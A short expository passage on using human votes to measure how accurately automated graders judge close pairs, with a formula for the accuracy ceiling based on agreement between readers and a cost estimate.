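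Human votes can also show how well graders do on close pairs in general, because errors in the labels of individual pairs average out. One vote on each of 1,000 pairs is enough to estimate a grader's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. A second vote from a different reader gives an idea of how high that accuracy could go. If A is the share of pairs on which the two readers agree, and nobody votes for a tie, the accuracy of a perfect grader must lie in this range:

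$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

For a given rate of agreement between readers, the ceiling on a grader's accuracy is lowest when every pair is either evenly split or unanimous, and highest when all pairs are split in the same proportion. If two readers agree on 60% of pairs, a perfect grader would match a single reader's vote between 60% and 72% of the time. A grader that is 70% accurate would have almost no room to improve, while one at 55% would have clear faults. In the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, a second vote per pair would have shown whether the best grader, which scored 68.6%, had room to improve.

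At one minute per vote and $15 an hour, two votes on each of 1,000 pairs would cost about $500. Testing a grader on close pairs is therefore cheap compared with having people do the grading instead.
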